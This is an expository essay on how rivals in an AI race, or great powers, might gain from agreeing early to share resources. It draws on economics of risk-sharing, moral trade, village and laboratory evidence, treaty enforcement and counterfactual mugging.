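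Suppose a group is considering a rule under which half its members would gain 10 units each and the other half would lose 6 each, for an average gain of 2 units. If nobody knows who will gain and everyone has an even chance, every risk-neutral member will vote for the rule. Once the losers know who they are, they will vote against it, and it will fail if it needs everyone's consent.

Each winner could make a side payment of 7 units to a loser and still be 3 units ahead. But some losers may claim larger losses than they have, some winners may leave others to pay, and a loser may doubt that the money will arrive after the rule has passed. The early vote is valuable only if such problems prevent the payments, and in that case the gain does depend on ignorance.

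Buchanan and Tullock used similar reasoning to explain why people would give up a veto. Under a unanimity rule, no decision can harm a member without their consent, but the group may spend a lot of time and effort reaching decisions. A person choosing a constitution weighs that time and effort against the harm that others' decisions might do to them. Everyone can therefore agree at the start to let later decisions pass without unanimous consent.

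This works better if the group will make many decisions. Suppose it adopts 20 rules like the one above, with winners and losers drawn anew for each. A member can expect to gain 40 units and has only about a 13% chance of ending up worse off. A member who knew they would lose every time would still refuse.

Firms in an AI race can also agree without a side payment if they don't know who will win. In the invented example with two firms, suppose each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 200. If neither knows who will win, each expects to lose 10 units by racing, so both would agree to stay out. If both know that the first firm will win, it expects to gain 20 units from racing while the other expects to lose 40, so the first will stay out only if the other pays it at least 20 units.

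But ignorance does not always help good rules pass. *Resistance to Reform* (1991), by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, describes a reform that would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 voters $1 each, for a total gain of $206. Suppose 49 of the winners already know they will gain. The other 51 voters know only that 2 of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of these 51 expects to lose about 76 cents, so they vote against the reform and defeat it.

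| Who knows their position | Votes for the reform | Result under majority rule | Result under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | Passes | Passes |
| 49 of the winners | 49 | Fails | Fails |
| Everybody | 51 | Passes | Fails |

The voters in this example are risk-neutral, so risk aversion cannot explain their opposition. If everybody were equally ignorant of their position, each voter would expect to gain $2.06 and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails because some of the winners already know they will gain, which leaves the remaining voters with poor odds.

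Fernandez and Rodrik show that this creates a bias towards the status quo. If voters reject a good reform, they never find out which of them would have gained, so the same majority can reject it again. If they accept a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, they can repeal it.

Uncertainty about future positions therefore helps most when the parties are roughly equally uncertain, as they are behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil. In a race with one clear leader and several weaker rivals, the leader may already know that it would lose more than it could gain from a rule on sharing.

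### If later bargaining were free

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient arrangement whoever held the legal rights at the start. For example, a factory whose smoke damages a laundry would install a filter if that cost less than the damage. The law would affect only whether the factory or the laundry paid for it.

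Suppose two rivals could bargain freely, with side payments and no breakdowns over private information, and the winner could be reliably forecast before either had spent anything on the race. They would not need to run the race. They would make every worthwhile trade, and those who gained from a good rule would pay those who lost to consent to it. An early agreement would add nothing to these gains.

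Risk-averse rivals would still lose the gain from insurance, which risk-neutral rivals never had, if they waited for the forecast before agreeing. So if the parties agree on the odds and want the same things, insurance is the only gain that requires them to agree before they learn who will win.

Coase thought real bargaining was costly, and much of his article is about what the law should do in that case. Bargaining would probably be very costly for the rivals in an AI race, because they have secrets to protect and no court can enforce a deal between governments. They may also have spent most of their resources, and taken most of the risk, by the time they know who will win.

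## Gains between linear parties who want different things

Two linear rivals have no reason to split a prize early if they want the same things from it. If they want different things, each can give up the parts it values least, and both can do better than they would expect to by racing for the whole prize. This holds even if racing uses up no resources and neither rival is averse to risk.

Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each movement has an even chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

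The two movements care most about different animals, though. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species and large, majestic animals than about multitudes of termites and cockroaches. So the welfarists could offer to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with insects that the large animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. If the ecologists thought this was about 60% as good as complete victory, each side would get 60 for sure instead of an expected 50.

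### Where the curve is

On a graph with the ecologists' score on one axis and the welfarists' on the other, the two possible victories are the points (100, 0) and (0, 100), and the race is a lottery between them. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, notes that if both parties are risk-neutral, lotteries between two options form a straight line. Both parties can gain only if some other option lies beyond that line.

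Tomasik illustrates the available compromises with a curve that bulges outward, on which the ecologists' score is 100 − W²/100 and W is the welfarists' score. The two sides score equally at about 61.8 each. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning the race, Nash's bargaining solution would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with expected scores of 80 and 20 from racing.

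Risk-averse rivals gain from splitting a prize because each one's utility is concave in resources. Two sides whose utilities are linear in every resource can also gain from a deal if they want different things, because the curve that bounds the outcomes they can reach together can still be concave. Suppose there are 50 habitats of large animals and 50 of insects. The ecologists get 1.6 points for each large-animal habitat that survives and 0.4 for each insect habitat that does. The welfarists get 0.4 points for each large-animal habitat they clear and 1.6 for each insect habitat. Each side would score 100 if it got its way everywhere, so an even chance of winning is worth 50. If they agree to keep all the large-animal habitats and clear all the insect ones, each side scores 80.

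Tomasik describes both movements as having diminishing returns to control, because each would satisfy its most important concerns first. But this isn't enough for both to gain from a deal. Suppose the welfarists also got 1.6 points for clearing a large-animal habitat and 0.4 for an insect one. Each side would still start with its most important habitats, but these would be the same for both. Whenever one side gained a point, the other would lose one, so the scores would always add up to 100 and no deal could be better than the race for both sides.

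### Stars for planets

The same reasoning applies to the resources that the winner of a race would control. Tomasik considers a race between one side that wants to create happy minds and another that wants to make paperclips. Because both sides are linear, they can bargain as if each already owned a miniature universe sized in proportion to its odds of winning. The first side needs stars to power its computers, and the second needs the iron and carbon in planets, so they can trade stars for planets.

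Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The first side gets 9 units of value from each star and 1 from each planet, and the paperclip makers get the reverse. If the first side has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 800 units from the race and the paperclip makers expect 200. They could instead agree to give the first side all the stars and 20 planets, and the paperclip makers the other 80 planets. The first side would get 920 units and the paperclip makers 720.

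Economists call the source of this gain comparative advantage. Glick and Lozada illustrate it with two countries, "Spain" and "Japan", that each face a straight-line trade-off between producing two goods. If the slopes differ, the countries can produce more in total when at least one specialises.

No deal can give a party more than it would get from complete victory, so a party with a chance p of winning can at most multiply its expected value by 1/p. At even odds, it can at most double its expected value. In the star example, the 80% favourite could gain at most 25%, while its rival could in principle get five times what it expected.

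### Resources that serve two values at once

Two sides can sometimes both benefit from the same resources without dividing them. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. They might create a single society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which Forethought calls a *hybrid good*.

For two linear rivals with even odds, the race is worth 50% as much to each side as its own ideal. They would prefer a hybrid, or shared society, that each side considers 70% as good as its ideal, but would rather race if it is only 40% as good. More generally, for a hybrid to make gains possible for both sides, the two percentages must add up to more than 100. The hybrid then lies beyond the straight line between the two ideals, and at any odds the rivals can find some mixture of the hybrid and their own ideals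 that both prefer to racing.

Tomasik notes that risk-neutral rivals gain nothing from a compromise if one wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and the two goals are mutually exclusive. But if someone designed a staple with room for paperclips inside, the staple makers could offer to include paperclips in return for a larger share of the resources. Suppose adding them didn't reduce the number of staples. Then even with only a few paperclips in each staple, the percentages of what each side could get with all the resources would add up to more than 100.

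It is unclear how many goals are this flexible. The blog post *Universes can specialize* discusses cooperation between agents in different universes who cannot communicate. Its author expects little compromise between rigid goals, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness, but more between looser ones, such as wanting all sentient beings to have reasonably happy lives. Emery Cooper, whose comments the post quotes, expects hybrids to matter a lot because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible.

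### Resources that matter more in some futures

Two linear parties can also trade if they care about resources in different futures, as Tom and Eve did in Dai's example. Forethought works through a case in which Ava and Ben, both risk-neutral, will each have 50 units whatever happens. They agree there is a 10% chance of a high-stakes future, in which it turns out that a larger total of well-being makes the world better. Ava could then do 100 times as much good with each unit. Ben has no strong moral views and values a unit equally in either future.

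Ben sells Ava all 50 of his units in the high-stakes future for 6 of hers in the low-stakes one.

| | High stakes (10%) | Low stakes (90%) | Expected value to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava without the deal | 50 | 50 | 545 |
| Ava with the deal | 100 | 44 | about 1,040 |
| Ben without the deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben with the deal | 0 | 56 | 50.4 |

Ben gains little in this example because Ava gives him only 6 low-stakes units, and he breaks even at about 5.6, since the low-stakes future is nine times as likely. But Ava would give him all 50 of her low-stakes units if she had to. She would still expect 1,000, and Ben would expect 90.

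Ava's gain is limited by how much Ben can sell. She can at most double her holdings in the high-stakes future, even if a unit there does a billion times as much good. The same would apply to two great powers of similar wealth.

In a large market of people who don't share her views, she would run into a different limit. Suppose she could swap units between the two futures at fair odds, so that each low-stakes unit bought nine high-stakes ones. Her 50 low-stakes units would buy 450, giving her 500 in the high-stakes future, or ten times what she started with. In general, if the favoured future has probability q and each unit does m times as much good there, she can multiply her expected impact by

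m/(qm + 1 − q).

For Ava, this is 100/10.9, or about 9.2. The result stays below 1/q, which is 10, however large m becomes. If the high-stakes future had a probability of 50%, she could at most double her impact, because she already owned 50 units in the future she cares about and can use the market only to concentrate her wealth there.

Ava and Ben can trade only because they value the two futures in different proportions. If Ben also valued each high-stakes unit 100 times as much, no trade would make both of them better off. They also need a way to decide which future has arrived. Forethought suggests that they name a trusted friend or a future AI model as arbiter, and cancel the deal if the arbiter reaches no verdict.

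### Goods that everyone values a little

A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did.

In the essay's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with a good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values both linearly, and values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Without an agreement, each would choose the simulations. If they all agreed to choose the shared good, each would get a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000 times as much to them as the single galaxy of simulations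 they gave up.

If N people each value a shared good 1/k as much as their own private good, funding the shared good together gives each of them N/k times the value they would get from funding their private goods separately. They all gain when N is greater than k.

A fuller model adds ordinary necessities and comforts. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is the person's spending on these basics, y is their spending on simulations of themselves and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. There is $100 trillion to spend. In the last two rows of the table, 10 billion people have $10,000 each.

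| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person deciding alone buys basics until another dollar of them adds less than 0.025 to utility, which happens at $400, and spends the rest on simulations. The shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, so the person gives it nothing. If everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives comes with a dollar from each of the others. The total of $10 billion adds 0.05 to that person's utility, twice what a dollar of simulations adds. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

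This result depends on the shape of people's preferences. Some people might spend a fixed fraction of their budget on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. Many people seem to behave this way today, since they rarely give much more after learning that a charity is very effective. Acting together makes shared goods cheaper for each of these people, but they don't spend any more on them.

Spreading resources among more people can also reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose that each person wants one unit for private use, gets nothing from a second, and values each unit spent on the shared good at 5% of the first private unit. With 1,000 units, a single owner would keep one and spend 999 on the shared good. Ten people acting together would keep one each and spend 990, because ten more units of shared spending would be worth only half as much to each person as their first private unit.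 The shared good can also get less than it would from a single owner if people have diminishing returns to private spending and can't coordinate.

Large groups also face a free-rider problem, since each person would rather let the others pay. Forethought models a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. In one case, 100 million people could each get a benefit worth $900 for $1, but the contract has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking effect. People refuse to sign because they expect their own signature to make no difference. Forethought therefore thinks taxation is the most promising way to pay for such goods.

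Two rivals can avoid this problem by writing a contract that needs both signatures, but each must value the shared good more highly than it would need to in a group of a million. If the two have even odds, each must value the good more than half as much as its own favourite use of the resources. With ten equally matched rivals, each would need to value it only more than a tenth as much.

Parties with opposing goals may both gain by giving to a third cause, even if each values it less than their own. In an example from Ord, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would cancel out, so both prefer to give the money to Oxfam. Even if each thought their own side's campaign was twice as effective as the other's, they would value the two donations together no more than $500 for their own side. They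 should still switch if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes a much larger shared project, in which the United States and China would build a single superintelligent AI "aligned to 'the good'".

### How much room linear views leave for trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are pessimistic about trade between people whose moral views are linear in resources and don't discount the future. The easy compromises involve someone whose values are not linear. For example, people with fairly ordinary values might be satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to total utilitarians. Two parties with linear views would both want all the galaxies, and each would probably have a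 very particular idea of the best way to use them.

People's ideas of what is good may diverge further as technology can do more. Good health serves almost everyone's goals today, but a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences, and which kinds of brain, were best.

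Forethought adds that people with similar views may have less to trade than people with very different ones, and calls this a "narcissism of small differences". For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different deities, and they agree nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so Annie and Bob could each probably make a better deal with her than with each other.

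This doubt is strongest for hybrid goods. Tomasik's ecologists can compromise because they care about variety and about some animals more than others. A party that wanted to turn all matter into the thing it valued most would have much less to concede.

Swapping stars for planets doesn't require a hybrid. Even rigid maximisers could do it, as long as neither could easily turn one resource into the other. Forethought lists differing needs for natural resources among the reasons trade could persist in an advanced civilisation. Ava and Ben don't need compatible goals either. However, two parties with cosmic ambitions might well care most about the same futures, and then they would have little to exchange.

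Moral public goods can help parties like Annie and Bob. They can't build a temple to both deities, but suppose each thinks feeding the poor is 60% as good as building their own temple. If each has an even chance of controlling all the money, the race is worth 50% to each of them and an agreement to feed the poor is worth 60%. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that this kind of trade works especially well among linear parties if enough of them share a goal. But they may not choose the goal with the widest appeal. Nationalists who value benefits to their own country 100 times as much as a good everyone shares would do better to cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

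Linear parties can have good reasons to trade, but if two rivals are evenly matched, each can at most double what it expects from the race. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, an even split gave each power 50 times its certainty equivalent. Two linear rivals with rigid and similar goals might gain no more from a deal than it would cost to negotiate.

### Which trades have to come early

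The million galaxy owners can wait to agree, because each will still have a galaxy to contribute next year and they don't need to be uncertain about anything to gain from an agreement. But Tomasik gives a practical reason for agreeing before anyone sets out to colonise space. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so representatives who met at its centre would need about 110 million years to travel there as radio signals and send back their decisions.

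Ava and Ben have to trade before they learn which future they are in, even if both will still be rich afterward. Once they know, claims on the other future would be worthless, as with Hirshleifer's corn.

Rivals in a race who want to swap resources, build a hybrid or fund a shared good have to agree while each still has a chance of winning, because that chance is what they trade. Waiting can lower their expected scores even before the race is over. In the habitat example, the ecologists and welfarists can each score 80 if they agree at even odds. Suppose they instead wait for news that will give one side an 80% chance of winning, and then use Nash's bargaining solution. The side that is ahead would score 87.5 and the other 50. Each side is equally likely to be ahead, so each has an expected score of 68.75 if they wait, which is 11.25 less than if they agree now.

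If they wait until the race is over, they can no longer make a deal. The winner could raise the loser's score from 0 to 80 by giving up 20 points of its own, but the loser would have nothing to offer in return.

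## Whether the agreement holds once the winner is known

In the example so far, a court or some other enforcer makes both rivals keep the agreement. Without an enforcer, the loser gets half the prize only if the winner chooses to hand it over. Both rivals can foresee that the winner might refuse, so they may see no point in signing.

The problem is less severe if the rivals will race repeatedly. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. The winner of one race may pay because it expects to lose some later races and will want the same help then. The strength of that motive depends on how much the parties mind risk.

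### Sharing that enforces itself

Suppose that in every period one of two parties gets 100 units and the other gets 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. They have agreed to share equally, so each ends up with 62.5 units per period. If either refuses to share, the agreement ends for good.

A party with square-root utility gets a utility of 10 from 100 units and about 7.91 from 62.5, so when it is lucky it can gain about 2.09 by keeping all 100. It then faces the gamble alone in every later period, with an expected utility of 7.5 instead of 7.91, an expected loss of about 0.41 each time. Parties usually give later periods less weight, because they are impatient or because the relationship might end. If each period counts for a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to 0.41 × d/(1 − d), which outweighs the gain if d is at least about 0.84.

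Less patient parties can still share a smaller amount. At d = 80%, the lucky party would refuse to hand over 37.5 units but would hand over about 28. At 75% it would hand over about 17, and at two-thirds or below it would hand over nothing.

The table shows how the requirement for equal sharing changes with g, the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Utility of both parties | Lowest d at which equal sharing enforces itself |
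|---|---|
| Linear (g = 0) | None |
| g = 0.1 | 97% |
| g = 0.25 | 92% |
| Square root (g = 0.5) | 84% |
| Logarithmic (g = 1) | 68% |

A lucky party with linear utility gains 37.5 units by keeping everything. It averages 62.5 units per period with or without the agreement, so it loses nothing later if the agreement ends. The threat of ending the insurance therefore never deters two such parties, however patient they are. Risk aversion gives parties a reason to keep the agreement as well as a reason to sign it. Laczó, in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, finds more generally that when the total does not vary, parties with more concave utility can sustain full sharing with less patience.

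Linear parties can still lose in other ways by breaking the agreement. If doing so started a rivalry that left each party 10 units worse off in every later period, equal sharing would be self-enforcing at a d of 79%.

A linear party can also lose the fee that a risk-averse partner pays it for insurance. In a 1988 model by Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, a risk-neutral employer offers a risk-averse worker a steadier wage than the market does. At any time, the worker can leave for a job at the market wage, and the employer can hire someone else at that wage. The employer may keep paying more than the market wage in bad times because it can pay less in good times. In the repeated example, if a linear party guarantees 59.4 units every period to a partner with square-root utility and keeps the other 65.6, it averages 3.1 units more than it would alone. Both would keep this arrangement if d were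 at least about 92%.

Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households can sustain without a court. In their model, payments depend only on the households' current incomes. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment*, let payments also depend on the past. Under the best arrangement, the parties then share risk fully in the long run if they are patient enough, but some risk always remains unshared if they are less patient.

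Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, give a simple rule for such arrangements. Two households with the same tastes keep last period's percentage split as long as both would still honour it. If one would rather leave, they raise its share by the smallest amount that persuades it to stay. It may then keep the larger share for several periods, so the help it gives works partly like a loan.

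Ligon and colleagues show that the same rule applies to a model of politics by Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul, which is closer to a race. Power passes back and forth between two parties by chance, and the party in power can divide a fixed pie as it likes. It shares some because it expects to be out of power again.

### Sharing in villages

Farmers in poor villages often insure one another without written contracts. Townsend's *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994) studied 40 households in each of three southern Indian villages from 1975 to 1984. Farming there was very risky. For castor, a cash crop in one village, the standard deviation of profits per unit of land was about as large as the average profit.

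If a village pooled all its risks, each household's consumption would rise and fall with the village average, and its own good or bad year would make no further difference. Townsend rejected this hypothesis statistically, but found that it was close to correct. In the main estimates, an extra rupee of total income or crop profit was associated with at most 0.14 rupees of extra consumption, and the median estimate was 0.05.

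This shows that households were fairly well insured, but not that self-interest enforced the insurance. The villages had their own ways of enforcing contracts, and households could also store grain, borrow or sell animals. Ligon and colleagues used six years of the same data to test whether limited enforcement could explain why the insurance was incomplete. They compared models with no sharing, full sharing and self-enforcing sharing. A self-enforcing model in which payments depend on the past fitted best in all three villages. The correlation between its predictions and actual consumption was 0.62 to 0.76, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for full sharing.

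They also measured how much a household's share of village consumption responded to its share of village income. The response was 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara, close to the model's predictions of about 12.5% and 13%. In Aurepalle it was 28%, more than twice the predicted 12.5%. This version of the model also predicted more inequality between households than there was. A version fitted to the level of consumption came closer on inequality but predicted almost no response to income.

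A self-enforcing agreement is hardest to sustain when someone has had a good year and is tempted to leave. In a group the size of a village, the model therefore implies that consumption responds more to gains in income than to losses. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that this does not match the data, and that a model of much smaller groups fits better. *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs* finds that the limits of self-enforcement sometimes restrict sharing in Pakistani villages, and that people use formal contracts to ease them.

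The evidence from villages is less clear on whether more risk-averse people share more. Townsend estimated that landless households were more risk-averse than households with land, yet they seemed less well insured, perhaps because they had less to offer in return. The theory is also less clear when more than two parties are involved. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* describes a model by Dubois (2005) in which the effect of risk aversion on full sharing depends on whether groups of households can break away or only single households can.

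### Sharing in the laboratory

Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, tested the theory directly at the University of California, Los Angeles. They put 94 participants into anonymous pairs who could not communicate. In each round, both members of a pair received a fixed income, and one, chosen at random, received 200 extra units. Each could then give units to the other.

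After every round, the computer either ended all the pairings or let them continue. The chance of continuing, which corresponds to d in the repeated example, was 80% in some sessions and 90% in others. Only one round, drawn at random at the end, counted for payment, so that participants could not rely on good and bad rounds to cancel out. The extra 200 units were worth almost $12.

Participants who received the extra units gave away an average of 24 units when the chance of continuing was 80%, and 49 when it was 90%. The researchers had also measured risk aversion by asking each person how much of 100 units they would put into a risky investment. When they received the extra units, someone who invested 30 gave away about 26 more units than someone who invested 80. Both results fit the theory, and neither would be expected if people gave only out of generosity.

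The next table compares the model's predictions with the median gifts of lucky participants when both members of a pair had the same fixed income. Full sharing would mean giving 100 units.

| Group and chance of continuing | Predicted gift | Actual gift |
|---|---|---|
| Less risk-averse, 80% | 0 | 15 |
| More risk-averse, 80% | 12 | 20 |
| Less risk-averse, 90% | 31 | 20 |
| More risk-averse, 90% | 100 | 70 |

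The less risk-averse group gave 15 units where the model predicts none, so self-interested insurance was probably not the only motive. The model also predicts larger gifts in pairs with unequal fixed incomes (120 units and 20) than in equal pairs, but lucky participants gave an average of 34 units in the unequal pairs and 47.5 in the equal ones. Charness and Genicot suggest that people in unequal pairs identify less easily with each other, or find it harder to settle on how much to give. Either problem could also arise between a strong power and a weak one.

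Outside enforcement still seems to help. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008) reports a field experiment in Zimbabwe in which people shared less risk when the rules bound them less. However, hiding who had broken a promise was sometimes associated with more sharing.

### When there is only one contest

A power that gains a decisive advantage faces no later race, so the prospect of needing help cannot give it a reason to keep the agreement. Something else has to make breaking it risky.

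Suppose the two powers in the 10,000-unit race have agreed to split everything evenly. The winner can keep the agreement, or it can try to take all 10,000 units and risk a punishment that leaves it with 1. With logarithmic utility, half of the units has a utility of 3.7 and the whole has a utility of 4, so a 7.5% chance of punishment cancels the gain. A winner with linear utility gains much more from the second half, so it would take the risk unless the chance of punishment was at least 50%.

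Before the race, each power also has to consider whether its rival would keep its word. A power that knows it would keep its own word would give up half if it won and might get nothing if it lost. Signing is worthwhile only if the rival is at least as likely to keep its word as the last column shows.

| Utility | Chance of punishment that keeps the winner honest | Chance that the rival pays that makes signing worthwhile |
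|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7.5% | 8% |
| Square root | 30% | 42% |
| Linear | 50% | 100% |

The figures for logarithmic utility are so low partly because the loser keeps only 1 unit. If losing or being punished left a power with 100 units, the figures would be about 15% and 18%. Even so, very risk-averse powers could sign a treaty they thought would probably fail. Forethought similarly argues that a sufficiently attractive deal doesn't have to be guaranteed to work. Linear powers have no such margin for failure when they split a fixed prize evenly at even odds.

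### Holding a great power to its word

Forethought discusses several ways to enforce an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Reputation and sanctions support many treaties today, but they would do little to deter a power that could take everything.

One approach is for the two powers to avoid a single decisive contest by keeping to the agreed balance as they grow, with each retaliating if the other grows too fast. This would turn the race into a long series of small steps, in which cheating gains a little now and puts all later cooperation at risk. It could restrain even linear powers, because they would be risking future growth as well as insurance. It would work only if both sides were patient, each could see what the other was doing, and no single breach could be decisive.

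Arms control offers a partial precedent. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Similarly, each power could leave the other some means of disabling its AI systems. But a power might be able to secretly build technology that gave it a decisive advantage, in which case balanced growth would fail when it was most needed.

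The powers could also agree on less at a time. A first treaty might cover only the resources they expect to use within 20 years and leave the rest for later talks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Each side would also gain less by breaking a smaller treaty. But as the treaty neared expiry, both sides might race for a stronger position in the next talks, and the current treaty could collapse. A short treaty also loses much of the insurance that made an early agreement attractive.

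A third possibility is for each power to commit itself in advance. It could put AI systems in charge of retaliation and program them to respond to any breach, even when retaliating no longer served any purpose. Or it could install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the treaty. A reliable device of this kind would also deter a linear power, since the damage could be made larger than any gain. But each government would have to inspect the other's system for proof that it would work as promised, since a hidden override would make it worthless.

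Finally, the two powers could build an enforcer together, such as a military force run by AI systems bound to uphold the treaty. But a force strong enough to do this would also be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI system might be easier to verify and harder to corrupt than a human command. The powers could also merge some institutions so that neither could easily act alone, as European states did with trade and currency. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. If they did so from the start, there would be less of a race to win.

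Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is "more hopeful than not", and notes that they could be combined. The best reason to combine them is that they fail in different ways. For example, balanced growth could deter cheating while the powers built and tested a joint enforcer. But several of the methods depend on untried technology, which the powers would have to trust before they knew who was ahead. Leaders might also refuse a deal with a 92% chance of betrayal when they actually had to decide, even if they would accept those odds in theory.

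### Paying after the coin has landed

Enforcement would be unnecessary if the winner would pay anyway. *Counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, is about whether a rational agent would do so.

A very reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You learn all this after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet the predictor again.

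If you could have committed before the toss, you would have gained 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. You would gain from committing even if your utility were linear in money, so the gain does not come from insurance. But now that you have seen tails, paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. Under *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it brings about, you should refuse.

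Those who would pay argue that agents disposed to pay end up richer on average. An agent that expected such offers and could rewrite its own decision rule would replace a rule of refusing with a rule of paying. Under Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received any evidence, and that plan includes paying on tails. On this view, the $100 is like an insurance premium in a year without a fire.

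The other side replies that a good disposition can produce a bad act. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make yourself someone who will later act irrationally, for instance to resist a threat. Likewise, you might be right to take a pill before the toss that would make you pay, but also right to refuse to pay if you had never taken it. You also never agreed to pay, unlike a homeowner who has signed an insurance contract.

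It is also unclear how much knowledge the agent should set aside. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and pays out if the digit is even. The digit is odd, and always was. Should the agent pay because it once didn't know that? An agent that ignores enough of what it has learned could keep paying for the sake of outcomes that were never possible. It might also imagine a second predictor that would have rewarded it for refusing. Defenders can answer that only predictors the agent had good reason to expect should count, but they then need to say at what point in time those expectations are judged.

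The main question is whether to judge a choice by its consequences from now on or as part of a plan chosen earlier. An agent's attitude to risk does not determine the answer, since both linear and very cautious agents could take either view.

In a race, the winner is similarly asked to concede something because the loser would have done the same if the result had gone the other way. Two rivals who value a fixed prize linearly gain nothing from being disposed to concede, since their agreement creates no surplus. But the ecologists and welfarists who care about different animals would each score 80 instead of an expected 50 if both were sure to honour their compromise. If the ecologists won, honouring it would mean giving up 20 points.

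Even ecologists who would pay Nesov's predictor have a reason to hesitate before keeping the agreement with the welfarists. The predictor is honest and knows what the ecologists would do, while the welfarists may be neither honest nor able to predict them. Unless both movements could check each other's intentions before the race, the ecologists would have only the welfarists' word that they would have kept the agreement if they had won.

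## How people, companies and states value very large amounts of resources

Rivals have an insurance motive for agreeing early only if at least one of them is risk-averse over the prize. Forethought proposes a treaty between the United States and China, and assumes that both are risk-averse over their shares of future resources. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make a similar assumption about most people and organisations, and conclude that an insurance-like scheme for sharing the gains from superintelligent AI would benefit nearly everyone while nobody knows who will build it.

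Such a scheme could be cheap. By their estimate, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. That growth would take only about six doublings.

### Whether abundance weakens the motive to grab

In a 2018 talk, the technology researcher Eric Drexler argued that very large growth makes it unwise to try to take everything. Suppose two parties each own half a unit. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than it started with. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same 10% share is 100 units, 200 times what that party started with. In Drexler's view, a party with a reasonable share of such a total has little to gain from taking the rest, while "greed brings risk" because others will resist.

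To test this, suppose a party can either have half of the enlarged total without a fight or try to take 90% of it. If it tries and fails, it goes back to the half unit it started with. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which it would still try.

| Growth of the total | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| 10 times | 47% | 33% | 20% |
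| 1,000 times | 44% | 26% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 times | 44% | 25% | 4% |

With logarithmic utility, raising a party's share from 50% to 90% is worth the same at every scale, because it always multiplies the party's holdings by 1.8. But the party has more to lose when the total is larger. If it tries to take 90% and fails, it ends up with 0.5 units, instead of a sure 0.75 if the total grows by half or a sure 500 if the total grows a thousandfold.

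If a party's utility is linear in resources, its possible gain and possible loss grow together, so it will accept a risk of about 44% however large the total is. Drexler's argument therefore works well for parties with logarithmic utility but hardly at all for those with linear utility.

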